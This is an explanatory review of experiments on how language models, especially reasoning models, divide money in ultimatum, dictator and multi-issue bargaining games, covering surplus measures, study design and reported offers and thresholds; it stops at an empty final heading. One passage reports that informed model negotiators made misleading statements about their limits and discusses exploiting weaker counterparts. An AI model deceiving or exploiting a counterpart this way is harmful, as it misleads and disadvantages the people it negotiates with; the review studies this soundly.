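# Fairness and exploitation by reasoning models in ultimatum games and multi-issue negotiations

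## What do bargaining games measure, and what is a reasoning model?

A bargaining game is an experiment in which two parties divide something of value, usually under a rule that both lose out if they fail to agree. Economists have run such games with human players for more than sixty years. Researchers now also run them with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because companies have begun to let these systems buy, sell and negotiate for people. Many of the newer systems are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The extra reasoning could help a model find deals that suit both sides, but it could also help the model work out how little the other side will accept or which false claim will move the price.

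### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a fixed sum, say $10, and a responder accepts or rejects it. Each takes the proposed share if she accepts, and both get nothing if she rejects. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982. *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) states the rules formally. The proposer chooses an amount x to keep and an amount y to offer, both nonnegative and adding up to the whole sum. The responder chooses δ, which is 1 if she accepts and 0 if she rejects. The proposer then earns δx and the responder earns δy.

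Suppose both players care only about their own money. A responder offered any positive y earns y by accepting and nothing by rejecting, so she accepts. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow, perhaps one cent, and keeps the rest. Game theorists call this the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best one at every point the game could reach, including points that play never gets to. A looser test, which requires only that neither player can gain by changing plans alone, allows almost any split. If the responder plans to refuse everything under $4, the proposer does best to offer exactly $4, and the responder can't gain by changing her plan either. The same holds for a threshold of $2 or $7. The stricter test excludes these outcomes because a responder who wants only money would not carry out her threat. If she had planned to refuse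 everything under $4 but was offered $3, she would accept it.

In experiments, people play differently. Güth and Kocher report that equal splits are the most common offer, that average offers are between 40% and 50% of the sum, and that acceptance drops quickly towards zero once offers fall below 20%. Henrich (2000) reports the same range of offers for industrial societies, with frequent rejection below 20%. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Researchers usually compare a model's play with offers near 40% and frequent rejection below 20%. Economists' explanations for the rejections include a dislike of inequality and a wish to punish.

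A proposer who offers 40% may not be generous. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, compares Kenyan farmers with American students. We can use its rejection rates to calculate what a purely selfish proposer would earn on average from each offer, by multiplying the amount kept by the chance of acceptance.

| Share offered | Farmers who accept | Proposer's expected share | Students who accept | Proposer's expected share |
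|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 54% |
| 20% | 10% | 8% | 65% | 52% |
| 30% | 52% | 36% | 85% | 60% |
| 40% | 96% | 58% | 90% | 54% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

A selfish proposer would do best to offer 40% to the farmers and 30% to the students. These were also the most common offers made by proposers in each group. So the offer alone doesn't show whether a proposer is fair or is selfish and good at predicting how the other side will respond. This matters when testing a model that may differ from other models mainly in how well it makes that prediction.

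Human results also depend on how the experiment is set up. Güth and Kocher recount that when experimenters auctioned off the two roles, equal splits nearly vanished and offers settled around a third, in line with the higher price that proposers had paid for their role. An experiment in villages in Northeast India, from which *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) takes its design, used sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller proportion and responders rejected low offers less often. Whether a model's offer of 30% counts as low or ordinary therefore depends on which human results it is compared with.

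The dictator game removes the responder's veto, so one player divides the sum and the other must accept the division. A selfish dictator gives nothing, whatever he believes about the recipient, so fear of rejection cannot explain a gift. People typically offer more in the ultimatum game than they give as dictators, and the difference roughly measures how much of an offer is meant to avoid rejection.

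Polachek and colleagues use that gap to test strategic reasoning. A model passes if it offers more when the other side can refuse. Five of their ten models passed. The test is reasonable, but a model that splits everything equally in both games will fail even if it understands both.

### Outside options, surplus and surplus share

Players in the ultimatum game get nothing without a deal, so only the sum being divided needs to be counted. In most negotiations, each side could go elsewhere. A party's outside option is what it gets if it makes no deal. The negotiation literature calls the best available outside option the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The outside option fixes the party's reservation value, the worst terms it can accept without being worse off than if it had walked away. In a sale, this is the reservation price, the least a seller can take or the most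 a buyer can pay.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark that pits language models against each other and against business students, turn these ideas into formulas. Write u for what a deal is worth to a party and b for what its outside option is worth. Then, for parties 1 and 2:

- surplus of party 1: s₁ = u₁ − b₁
- total surplus: S = s₁ + s₂
- surplus share of party 1: s₁ / S

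*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a seller who can get $1.00 for a kilogram of rice on the open market and a buyer who would pay $2.00 for it there. Any price between the two leaves both better off than the market would. If they settle on $1.75, the seller gains $1.75 − $1.00 = $0.75 and the buyer gains $2.00 − $1.75 = $0.25. The total surplus is $1.00, the difference between the two market prices, and the seller gets 75% of it.

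We could not have worked out the split from the price alone. If the buyer's limit had been $2.50, the same $1.75 price would have split the gain evenly, with $0.75 for each side. Experimenters need to know both limits to score a negotiation, which is one reason they assign limits to the players instead of studying real-world sales.

For an even split the usual reference is the solution that Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed. It picks the deal that makes the product of the two parties' gains as large as possible. For the rice, at price p, that product is

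(p − 1.00) × (2.00 − p).

The product of the two sides' gains is 0.1875 at $1.75 and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at $1.50, halfway between their limits. The solution falls at the midpoint because each side values an extra cent the same at every price, which the scoring rules of these experiments guarantee. Nash derived the solution from conditions that a reasonable division should meet, including that parties in identical positions get identical gains. It is a standard for judging how even a division is, and doesn't predict what bargainers will do, especially when they don't know each other's limits.

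Some studies report the split in another unit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use the seller's advantage, which is the seller's gain minus the buyer's, divided by the total surplus. At a price of $1.75, the advantage is +0.50. When a deal takes place, the seller's share of the surplus is half the advantage plus one half, or 75% in this case.

The same accounting applies to the ultimatum game. Both outside options are zero, so the surplus is the whole sum, and the share offered is the responder's share of the surplus if she accepts. In negotiations over several issues, however, the parties can enlarge the total by trading concessions. A smaller share may then be worth more money, so the share alone does not measure how much a party gains.

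The formula breaks down in two cases. The first is when talks fail, because there is no surplus to divide. A model that often walks away can get good shares in the deals it closes but earn less overall. Miceli-Barone and colleagues count a failed negotiation as zero for both sides, while Zhu and colleagues list deal rates separately, which ranged from 78.9% to 96.5% across their 13 models. The second is when a party mistakenly accepts a deal worse than its outside option. If the rice seller accepted $0.90, the seller's share would be −10% and the buyer's 110%. Such mistakes were rare in *PieArena*, but one model, ERNIE-4.5, avoided them only 95% of the time.

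### Reasoning models and how to compare them

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A non-reasoning model starts its answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes a chain of intermediate steps, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens long, and then uses it to answer. Developers usually train models to do this with reinforcement learning. They give the model problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics and programming, and adjust it to make chains like those that led to correct answers more likely. In a negotiation, the counterpart normally sees only the final message. Many current models can work either way, with a switch that turns reasoning on or a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how much the model reasons.

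This training does not specify how a model should treat a counterpart. In its reasoning chain, a model may follow the textbook argument and offer one cent, or it may equally take into account that people refuse such offers and offer 40%. Polachek and colleagues found chains in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 considers how little it can offer without risking a rejection. This is the calculation in the table above, and its result depends on what kind of counterpart the model assumes it faces.

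Learning what reasoning does requires comparing models that reason with models that do not, and some of the available comparisons are much more useful than others.

The best evidence comes from running the same model with reasoning on and off, or at several levels of effort. If the experimenter keeps the prompt and other settings the same, any change in the offers comes from the change in mode. But the developer has trained the model to behave in a certain way in each mode, so turning reasoning on may change the model's manner as well as make it calculate more. A result for one model may not hold for another.

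The second comparison is between sibling models, a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from the same developer, ideally built on the same base model. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 from the same base as its chat model V3. Siblings like these share much of what they learned, but their later training was separate, and that training also shapes tone, agreeableness and ideas of fairness. A gap between siblings is therefore good reason to suspect that reasoning is the cause, but not enough to be sure.

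Comparing unrelated models is the most common way to test the effect of reasoning, and the weakest. The bargaining study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for example, compares three reasoning models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B) with two non-reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7). In one condition, the seller knew both sides' limits and the buyer knew only a range for the seller's. The non-reasoning sellers kept 29% and 28% of the surplus, and the reasoning sellers kept 33%, 41% and 42%. This difference could come from reasoning or from the developer, since both non-reasoning models are Anthropic's and none of the reasoning models is. The pattern disappeared when the buyer was the informed side. The non-reasoning buyers then kept 32% and 35%, and the reasoning buyers kept 37%, 33% and 35%.

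The study's division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also imprecise. Its prompt had every agent write out free-form reasoning before replying, so the "non-reasoning" models did some reasoning too. The reasoning models also had very different token limits, with 2,048 for the two GPT models, including reasoning, and 81,920 for Qwen. The two Claude models have an extended-thinking mode, and testing them with it on and off would have given a stronger comparison, but the researchers left it off to save money.

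### Self-play and cross-play

The choice of opponent matters as much as the choice of model. In self-play, which Zhu and colleagues call mirror-play, a model negotiates with a copy of itself. In cross-play, it negotiates with a different model.

Self-play cannot show which model is the stronger bargainer. The two copies' shares add up to 100% in every deal, so a model's average share over both seats is always 50%, however well it bargains. All five models in the study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues bargained with copies of themselves. When both sides knew both limits, GPT-5.5 took 50.1% of the surplus as buyer and 49.9% as seller. This nearly even split could reflect skill, fairness, or two negotiators who are clumsy in the same way.

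Self-play can show whether copies of a model reach a deal, how much total surplus they achieve when they can make trade-offs across several issues, and whether one role does better than the other. The figures above for informed sellers are of this last kind. They measure how a model does as a seller against itself as a buyer, so a seller that looks "softer" may have faced a tougher buyer.

Cross-play breaks the symmetry. If model A regularly takes more than half against model B from both seats, A is the stronger of the two in that game. The qualification about seats is important because roles are seldom equal. In *PieArena* each model met each opponent six times in each role, and the researchers balanced who spoke first. They then fitted a statistical model in which a party's expected surplus share depends on the difference in skill between the two models, on the role and on the speaking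 order:

logit(expected share) = skill₁ − skill₂ + speaking-order effect + role effect

The logit turns a share between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, with one half becoming zero. In the scenario where a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a price, the estimated role effect on this scale was 0.47 for models without added scaffolding. If both sides are equally skilled and speaking order is ignored, one role gets about 62% of the surplus and the other 38%. A study that always gave the reasoning model the favored role could therefore report a large advantage that had nothing to do with reasoning. Speaking first had a small negative effect, reducing an even share by roughly three percentage points.

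Cross-play ranks models but can't show why one ranks above another. If GPT-5 beats a non-reasoning model from another company, the cause may be some difference between the models other than reasoning. The cleanest design would have one model bargain against the same set of opponents, in both roles, first with reasoning on and then with it off.

### Low offers, unequal outcomes, exploitation and deception

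Studies of bargaining models often move between these four as if each implied the next. They come apart easily.

A low offer can lead to an equal outcome. If a proposer offers the Kenyan farmers 10%, the farmers reject the offer and both sides get nothing. The proposer may have been greedy, made a mistake, or reasonably guessed that the responder would accept a low offer, and the dictator game helps distinguish these explanations.

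An unequal outcome can have many causes. One role may carry an advantage, or one side may have opened with a bold demand. The outcome can even favour the side one would expect to lose. Game theory predicts that when only one party knows both limits, that party will capture most of the surplus, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the reverse in all five of their models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of the surplus as a buyer who did not know the seller's limit, because the seller, who knew both limits, made concessions towards the buyer's aggressive opening offers. The split was unequal even though neither side profited from the other's ignorance.

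Here, exploitation means taking a larger share of the surplus *because* the counterpart is weaker, worse informed or too trusting. Showing this causal link requires testing whether the model's share rises when a weak counterpart replaces a strong one, with the role, limits and information held fixed. The definition does not require intent, so a model that haggles the same way with everyone but gains more from the weak still exploits them, though one may judge it less harshly than a model that spots weakness and presses harder.

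The form of deception that matters most in bargaining is misstatement, a false or misleading claim about one's own reservation value, costs or outside option. Misstatement differs from keeping quiet about one's limit, which most people regard as ordinary haggling. Miceli-Barone and colleagues include this distinction in their scale, on which another language model rates the party that knows both limits from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholds information without lying) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). When only one party knew both limits, that party averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in all five models, below the score for merely withholding information. These informed parties still got less than half of the surplus, so treating misleading statements as proof of exploitation would have wrongly identified their counterparts as the victims.

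## Do reasoning models offer less in the ultimatum game?

Good reasoning does not automatically recommend a low offer. If x is the share offered and p(x) is the chance of acceptance, a selfish proposer's expected share, as calculated earlier for the farmers and the students, is

(1 − x) × p(x).

A larger offer leaves the proposer with less but is more likely to be accepted, so the best offer depends on how quickly the chance of acceptance rises. The table shows this calculation for two hypothetical responders, one that tends to reject low offers, roughly as people do, and one that accepts any offer.

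| Share offered | Chance that the wary responder accepts | Proposer's expected share, wary responder | Proposer's expected share, responder who accepts anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 27% | 90% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 40% | 80% |
| 30% | 0.80 | 56% | 70% |
| 40% | 0.95 | 57% | 60% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |

Against the wary responder, 40% is narrowly the best offer. Raising the offer from 30% to 40% cuts the proposer's share by a seventh but increases the chance of acceptance by almost a fifth. Raising it again to 50% cuts the share by a sixth and increases the chance by only a twentieth. Against the responder who accepts anything, the smallest offer is best.

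A model rarely has enough information to tell which kind of responder it faces. If it assigns probability q to the accept-anything kind, the overall chance of acceptance is q + (1 − q) × p(x). Of the five offers, 40% is best only while q is below about 9%. The best offer is 30% when q is between 9% and 59%, and 10% when q is higher. If wary responders always refuse 1%, an offer of 1% beats all the others once q passes 75%. Two models with the same goal could therefore do this arithmetic perfectly and still offer 40% and 1%, because they use different values of q. Reasoning would lower offers only if it made a model give less weight to fairness or predict that responders are more willing to accept low offers, or if models that answer directly were already offering too much.

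### Ten models under instructions that favor low offers

Polachek and colleagues asked ten models to divide five sums, from 20 to 200,000 rupees. They told each model either that it had no wealth or that it already had 493 rupees, and ran each condition 150 times. Each model received 3,000 queries across the ultimatum and dictator games.

The ultimatum instructions come from the experiment in Indian villages and include the textbook argument for making the smallest possible offer. The economists who ran that experiment chose this wording to encourage low offers. Their human proposers offered 19% on average, about half the usual offer, so a model in this study only had to offer more than 19% to offer "more than humans".

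The paper also leaves unclear which models reasoned. Polachek and colleagues write that only DeepSeek-R1 generates a chain of thought before answering, and they report no reasoning settings. But the model identifiers they list do not fit that description. The model they call GPT-5.1 has the identifier of GPT-5, which reasons by default and hides its chain of thought from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers. Their "Opus 4.1" has the identifier of Claude Opus 4.5, which, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasons only if the user switches on extended thinking. Moonshot AI built Kimi K1.5 in versions with long and short reasoning, and the identifier does not show which version they queried. So three of the ten models probably reasoned, and perhaps Kimi K1.5 did too.

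The table gives averages over the four sums that the villagers also divided.

| Model | Reasoning when queried? | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (labeled GPT-5.1) | Yes, by default | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, by default | 38% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K1.5 | Unclear | 6% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably not | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | No | 34% | 46% |
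| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 28% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | No | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (labeled Opus 4.1) | Probably not | 20% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 2% | 8% |
| Human proposers | | 19% | not tested |

Reasoning models made the two highest offers and the second lowest. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has no reasoning mode, made the lowest. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to rule out an effect of reasoning, but the study doesn't support the idea that reasoning models as a group offer less.

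All three reasoning models offered more when the responder could refuse, as a strategic proposer should. Only two of the six models that probably did not reason did the same. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave away nearly half as dictators and offered less once the responder could refuse. One possible explanation is that the ultimatum instructions contain a longer argument for a tiny offer than the dictator instructions do, and a model that answers immediately follows that emphasis. Because the prompt demanded a bare number, a model without a reasoning mode could not work anything out first. Three models is a very small sample, though, and some of the failures were marginal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts as a failure even though, with 2,000 rupees at stake, it offered 40% in the ultimatum game and gave 20% as dictator.

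DeepSeek-R1 mostly made offers like those of a textbook selfish player. Its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, and as dictator it gave almost nothing. But its reasoning could also take account of how people usually play. Polachek and colleagues publish two of its reasoning chains, both about dividing 20 rupees, and both include the points that proposers typically offer 30% or more and that responders often refuse less than 20%. The second also includes the point that the instructions push towards one rupee, and it goes back and forth at length between following them and answering as a person would. Both chains end with an offer of 5 rupees, or 25%. They can't be typical, because R1's average offer for that sum was 6%.

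The instructions describe a responder who accepts anything, and R1 seems usually to have expected its responder to do the same. If so, its low offers reflect what the experimenters told it more than how it would treat a person. Its gifts of nothing in the dictator game don't show how it would treat a person either, because the instructions for that game also recommend the minimum.

The five sums allow another check on the quality of the reasoning. Refusing becomes more expensive as the sum grows, so a proposer who calculates well should offer a smaller share. The villagers' offers fell from 24% at 20 rupees to 12% at 20,000. GPT-5's fell from 50% to 42% over the same range, but rose to 48% at 200,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 45% to 35% between 20 and 200 rupees and then hardly moved. R1 offered 6% of the smallest sum and between 2% and 4% of the others, though part of that drop is because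 one rupee is already 5% of 20. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell at every step. So reasoning did not reliably make models offer a smaller share as the stakes rose.

### Giving when the other side cannot refuse

Cleaner comparisons exist for the dictator game. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from each of five families 100 times each in six games. Their dictator prompt, printed in an earlier version of the paper, contains no advice. The model has 100 points, its partner has none, and the model decides how many to give. Everything else, including any future interaction, is described as uncertain.

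| Models | Gift without reasoning | Gift with reasoning | Kind of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% | Siblings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% | Siblings |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% | Siblings on the same base |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 32.1% | Same model, mode off and on |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.0% | 9.9% | Same model, mode off and on |

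The gift was smaller with reasoning in all five families, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The last two rows are better evidence than the sibling pairs because they compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on reduced Claude's gift by 9 points and Qwen's by 40.

The averages don't show how differently the models behaved. R1 gave close to 28% in nearly every trial. Qwen's gifts varied so much that the figures are consistent with it giving half in about one trial in five and nothing in the rest. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99 of 100 trials, while o1 gave nothing in 16.

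Smaller gifts can be closer to what people give. People give away 28% on average, according to the earlier reviews that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses as its benchmark. R1, Gemini Flash-Thinking and Claude with extended thinking all came within about four percentage points of that average, while the models answering directly gave close to half. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Modig and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that most models favor equal splits in games of this kind. In most of Li and Shirado's model families, reasoning moved the model away from the equal split, but only Qwen went far below the human average.

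In Li and Shirado's ultimatum game, the models acted only as responders and named the least they would accept, so the study did not test whether reasoning models make lower offers.

The dictator results can't replace the missing offers either, because a dictator's offer can't be refused. A model could become less generous but still offer as much in the ultimatum game to avoid refusal. GPT-5 came close to doing this in the Indian-village design, where it gave 31% as dictator and offered 45% when the responder could refuse.

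Other experiments suggest why results might differ between the two games. Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o in a public goods game. Each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pool, which is doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of her own 100 points, so keeping them always earns her more. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when Li and Shirado had it write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Bin Tareaf found an even larger effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to betray the other. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered cooperation by 99 percentage points. Each experiment compared the same model under different instructions, so the effect came from the reasoning or from the request for it.

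In a single round of either game, a player's most profitable choice is the same whatever the other players do. A model that reasons about how to maximize its payoff will therefore stop cooperating, and it will give nothing as a dictator. In the ultimatum game, the same reasoning could just as well lead it to offer 40%, because the responder may reject a lower offer. Li and Shirado suspect that reasoning models learn to maximize their own payoff from training on competitive tasks, but they did not test this.

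### Developers and model generations

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, around the human average, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. The paper doesn't report ultimatum offers for individual models, so it is unclear how much less. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and players could see the full history. A proposer in a repeated game can learn from refusals, so these offers are not directly comparable with one-shot offers. The frontier models played each of their pre-programmed opponents only once per game.

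Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its reasoning capability does. The evidence for this is thin, because the supporting table gives averages by developer and does not divide the variation among possible causes. The paper also lists GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro as non-thinking models, although all three reason by default.

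Even if those labels were corrected, the results would not show a simple effect of reasoning, because reasoning models would be near both the bottom and the top of the cooperation range. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini cooperated least of the 25 models, in 1.5% and 6.3% of rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2%.

Affonso's data include two models run with reasoning off and on, and reasoning made hardly any difference to how often they cooperated. Over the ten games that measure cooperation, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate went from 39.8% without reasoning to 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5% to 26.5%. Both changes are small enough to be chance. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%.

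These results contrast with the large drops that Li and Shirado found when they switched reasoning on. Differences between the models may be enough to explain this. The number of rounds probably matters too, because cooperation can benefit players who meet again, which gives a model that calculates a reason to keep cooperating.

Changes over time are also evidence against a single effect of reasoning. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies were moving towards reasoning models in those years, so something else in training must have outweighed any consistent effect of reasoning for at least one of them. OpenAI's decline also did not extend to every later model, since GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of rounds.

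These cooperation rates cannot be converted into offers. Affonso found that models which cooperated more did not demand less when they bargained, so the two seem to be separate traits. Affonso's published data may already allow a direct test, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both played the ultimatum game with reasoning off and on. Comparing their offers as proposers in the two settings would come closer to answering the question than anything in the paper.

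Bin Tareaf collected one-shot offers from 12 smaller, openly available models, but they provide only weak evidence that reasoning lowers offers. The only reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, made the lowest average offer, 20%. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B each offered almost as little, 22%, without reasoning. Offers also varied widely between related models that weren't reasoning. Qwen3-4B, from the same family as Qwen3-8B, offered 50% with its reasoning mode off, 28 points more than Qwen3-8B. Bin Tareaf could have tested the Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, but kept it off throughout.

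The newest models in these comparisons, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from early 2026. Offers from OpenAI's and Google's models have swung so widely that it would be rash to extrapolate these results to later models.

### Prompt wording and a famous game

DeepSeek-R1 gave 27.6% as dictator in Li and Shirado's experiment and practically nothing in Polachek and colleagues', although it was reasoning in both. The two groups used different currencies and reached the model through different companies' servers, but the most likely cause of the difference is that Polachek and colleagues' prompt advised proposers to give the minimum. The gap of almost 28 points is larger than the 21-point gap between R1 and V3 under Li and Shirado's wording, so a study that compared R1 under one prompt with V3 under the other could greatly misstate the effect of reasoning.

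Much smaller changes can also affect offers. Polachek and colleagues used two versions of the ultimatum prompt. Both begin by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and the second repeats the request near the end. The repetition alone raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15. R1's offers rose by 8 points, which roughly tripled them. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's offers changed by less than one point.

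The 493 rupees of existing wealth had no clear effect on the villagers but cut the offers of GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 by about 15 points. The same wealth cut the offers of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 by only about 4, 2 and 1 points. Reasoning may not explain these smaller cuts, because wealth also hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was probably not reasoning. The cuts may be smaller because the models are newer.

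The language of the prompt appears to matter less. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), where models could exchange several proposals, opening offers averaged 41% in Punjabi, 43% in English and 46% in Hindi. Offers varied far more within each language than the averages did between languages. The averages pool all the pairings of models, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to language.

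A plainer prompt would remove some of these problems. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that specifies who proposes, how much there is to divide ($100) and what happens after a rejection (both sides get nothing), and then requests a whole number. It includes no argument for a low offer and no request to imitate a human.

Even with a neutral prompt, results are hard to interpret because models have read about this game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that models may reproduce human patterns as responders because the ultimatum game is so widely studied and well represented in their training data. As proposers, models can recall that people offer about 40%, or that game theory recommends the smallest possible amount, without calculating anything. R1's published chains contain both answers, and much of the back-and-forth in the longer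 one is about which answer the prompt calls for.

Changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong is one way to tell whether a model is remembering that answer or calculating its own. Bin Tareaf did this by giving responders 40 points for refusing, then showed each model a fixed set of offers between 10 and 50 points. A responder who wants the most points should now refuse every offer below 40.

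The small version of R1 was the only one of the 12 models to do so, refusing offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepting those of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have guaranteed it 40. Its cut-off was close to a third of the sum, near the point where people start refusing in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B, also with reasoning off, accepted even 10 points when it could have had 40.

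This result favors reasoning, though it comes from a single small model, and the test didn't include a non-reasoning version of it. The same change would also be a useful test of proposers. If a responder gets 40 points for refusing, one that maximizes its points would reject anything less, so a proposer that still offers one point, or 30, is probably repeating an answer it learned from the ordinary game.

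## Do reasoning models accept lower offers?

A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 and costs the proposer $8. The usual explanations for such refusals, according to *Sparks of Rationality*, are concern for fairness, anger at a broken norm and self-respect. Economists have also written a formula for the motive, which uses a responder's lowest acceptable offer to measure how much she minds getting less than the proposer.

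### Envy and the lowest acceptable offer

The formula comes from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, in which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) assumed that people want money but also dislike unequal outcomes. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the outcome is worth

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The number α measures envy, or how much the player minds having less than the other. The number β measures guilt about having more. Now suppose the sum is 1 and the responder is offered a share s below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth

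s − α(1 − 2s).

Refusing is worth zero, because both players get nothing and neither is ahead. The responder therefore accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, which rearranges to

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

A responder who cares only about money has α = 0 and accepts any offer. With α = 0.5 the lowest acceptable share is 25%, and with α = 1 it is 33%. It stays below 50% for any α, because an equal split gives no cause for envy.

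We can also calculate α from a responder's threshold t, using α = t / (1 − 2t). Someone who refuses every offer below 20% has an α of one third.

In the formula, envy and guilt are separate, so a model can give less as dictator without accepting less as responder. The threshold is also a fixed share of the sum, whether the sum is $10 or $10,000.

A high acceptance threshold doesn't prove that a responder cares about fairness. A responder with no envy may refuse a low offer if she expects to meet the proposer again and hopes for a better offer next time.

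### Thresholds with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado also tested their five pairs of models as responders. In the earlier version of their paper, they prompted each model for a minimum acceptable offer between 0 and 100 points and explained that it would reject any lower offer and accept any other. A result of 0.100 therefore means that the model demanded 10 of the 100 points on average, not that it accepted 10% of offers, although a column heading in that version labels the figure an acceptance rate.

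| Models | Lowest acceptable offer without reasoning | With reasoning | Kind of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 10.0% | 6.8% | Siblings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Thinking | 9.2% | 7.6% | Siblings |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.0% | 21.9% | Siblings on the same base |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.1% | 22.1% | Same model, mode off and on |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 21.2% | Same model, mode off and on |

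Reasoning models demanded less than their non-reasoning counterparts in three families and more in two. The OpenAI and Google differences may be due to chance. For OpenAI the p-value is 0.083, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in twelve even if the two models did not differ. The other three differences are too large to attribute to chance.

The last two rows are the best evidence. Switching reasoning on lowered Qwen's demand by 6 points but raised Claude's by 2. Claude's change is tiny in practice and is statistically detectable only because its answers barely varied. The largest change, 12 points for R1, is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing two sibling models.

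These results differ sharply from those in the dictator game, where the reasoning models gave less in all five families. R1 gave away 21 points less than V3 and demanded 12 points more. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can account for both differences if R1 has a lower guilt parameter and a higher envy parameter. But R1's choices may instead reflect information about how people play. Its gift was close to the human average, and its demand of 22% is close to the level at which people start refusing often.

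Larger differences appear between unrelated models. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models for the lowest share they would accept of sums from $10 to $10,000. The two reasoning models gave minimums of 0.23% on average (GPT-5 mini) and 16.5% (a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1). For the models without reasoning, the minimums were 10% for Llama 3.3 70B, 12% for Gemma 3, 36% for Llama 3.2 3B and 47% for Mistral 7B. GPT-5 mini's minimum was therefore the lowest of the six, but the other reasoning model's was higher than those of two models without reasoning.

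It is also unclear how much GPT-5 mini reasoned. The researchers limited every model except DeepSeek's to 200 tokens. If that limit covered GPT-5 mini's hidden chain of thought, the model could reason only briefly.

Some models' thresholds depended heavily on the size of the sum, but GPT-5 mini's stayed near zero throughout, as it would for a responder who wants only money. The fitted trend for DeepSeek's model falls from about 24% of $10 to about 4% of $10,000, which no fixed value of α can produce. The villagers in India also refused low offers less often when more money was at stake. Llama 3.3's trend rises from about 6% to 14% over the same range. On these trends, DeepSeek's model is harder to satisfy than Llama at $10 but easier at $10,000, so an experiment that used only one of these sums would miss the reversal.

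### Refusals under induced emotion

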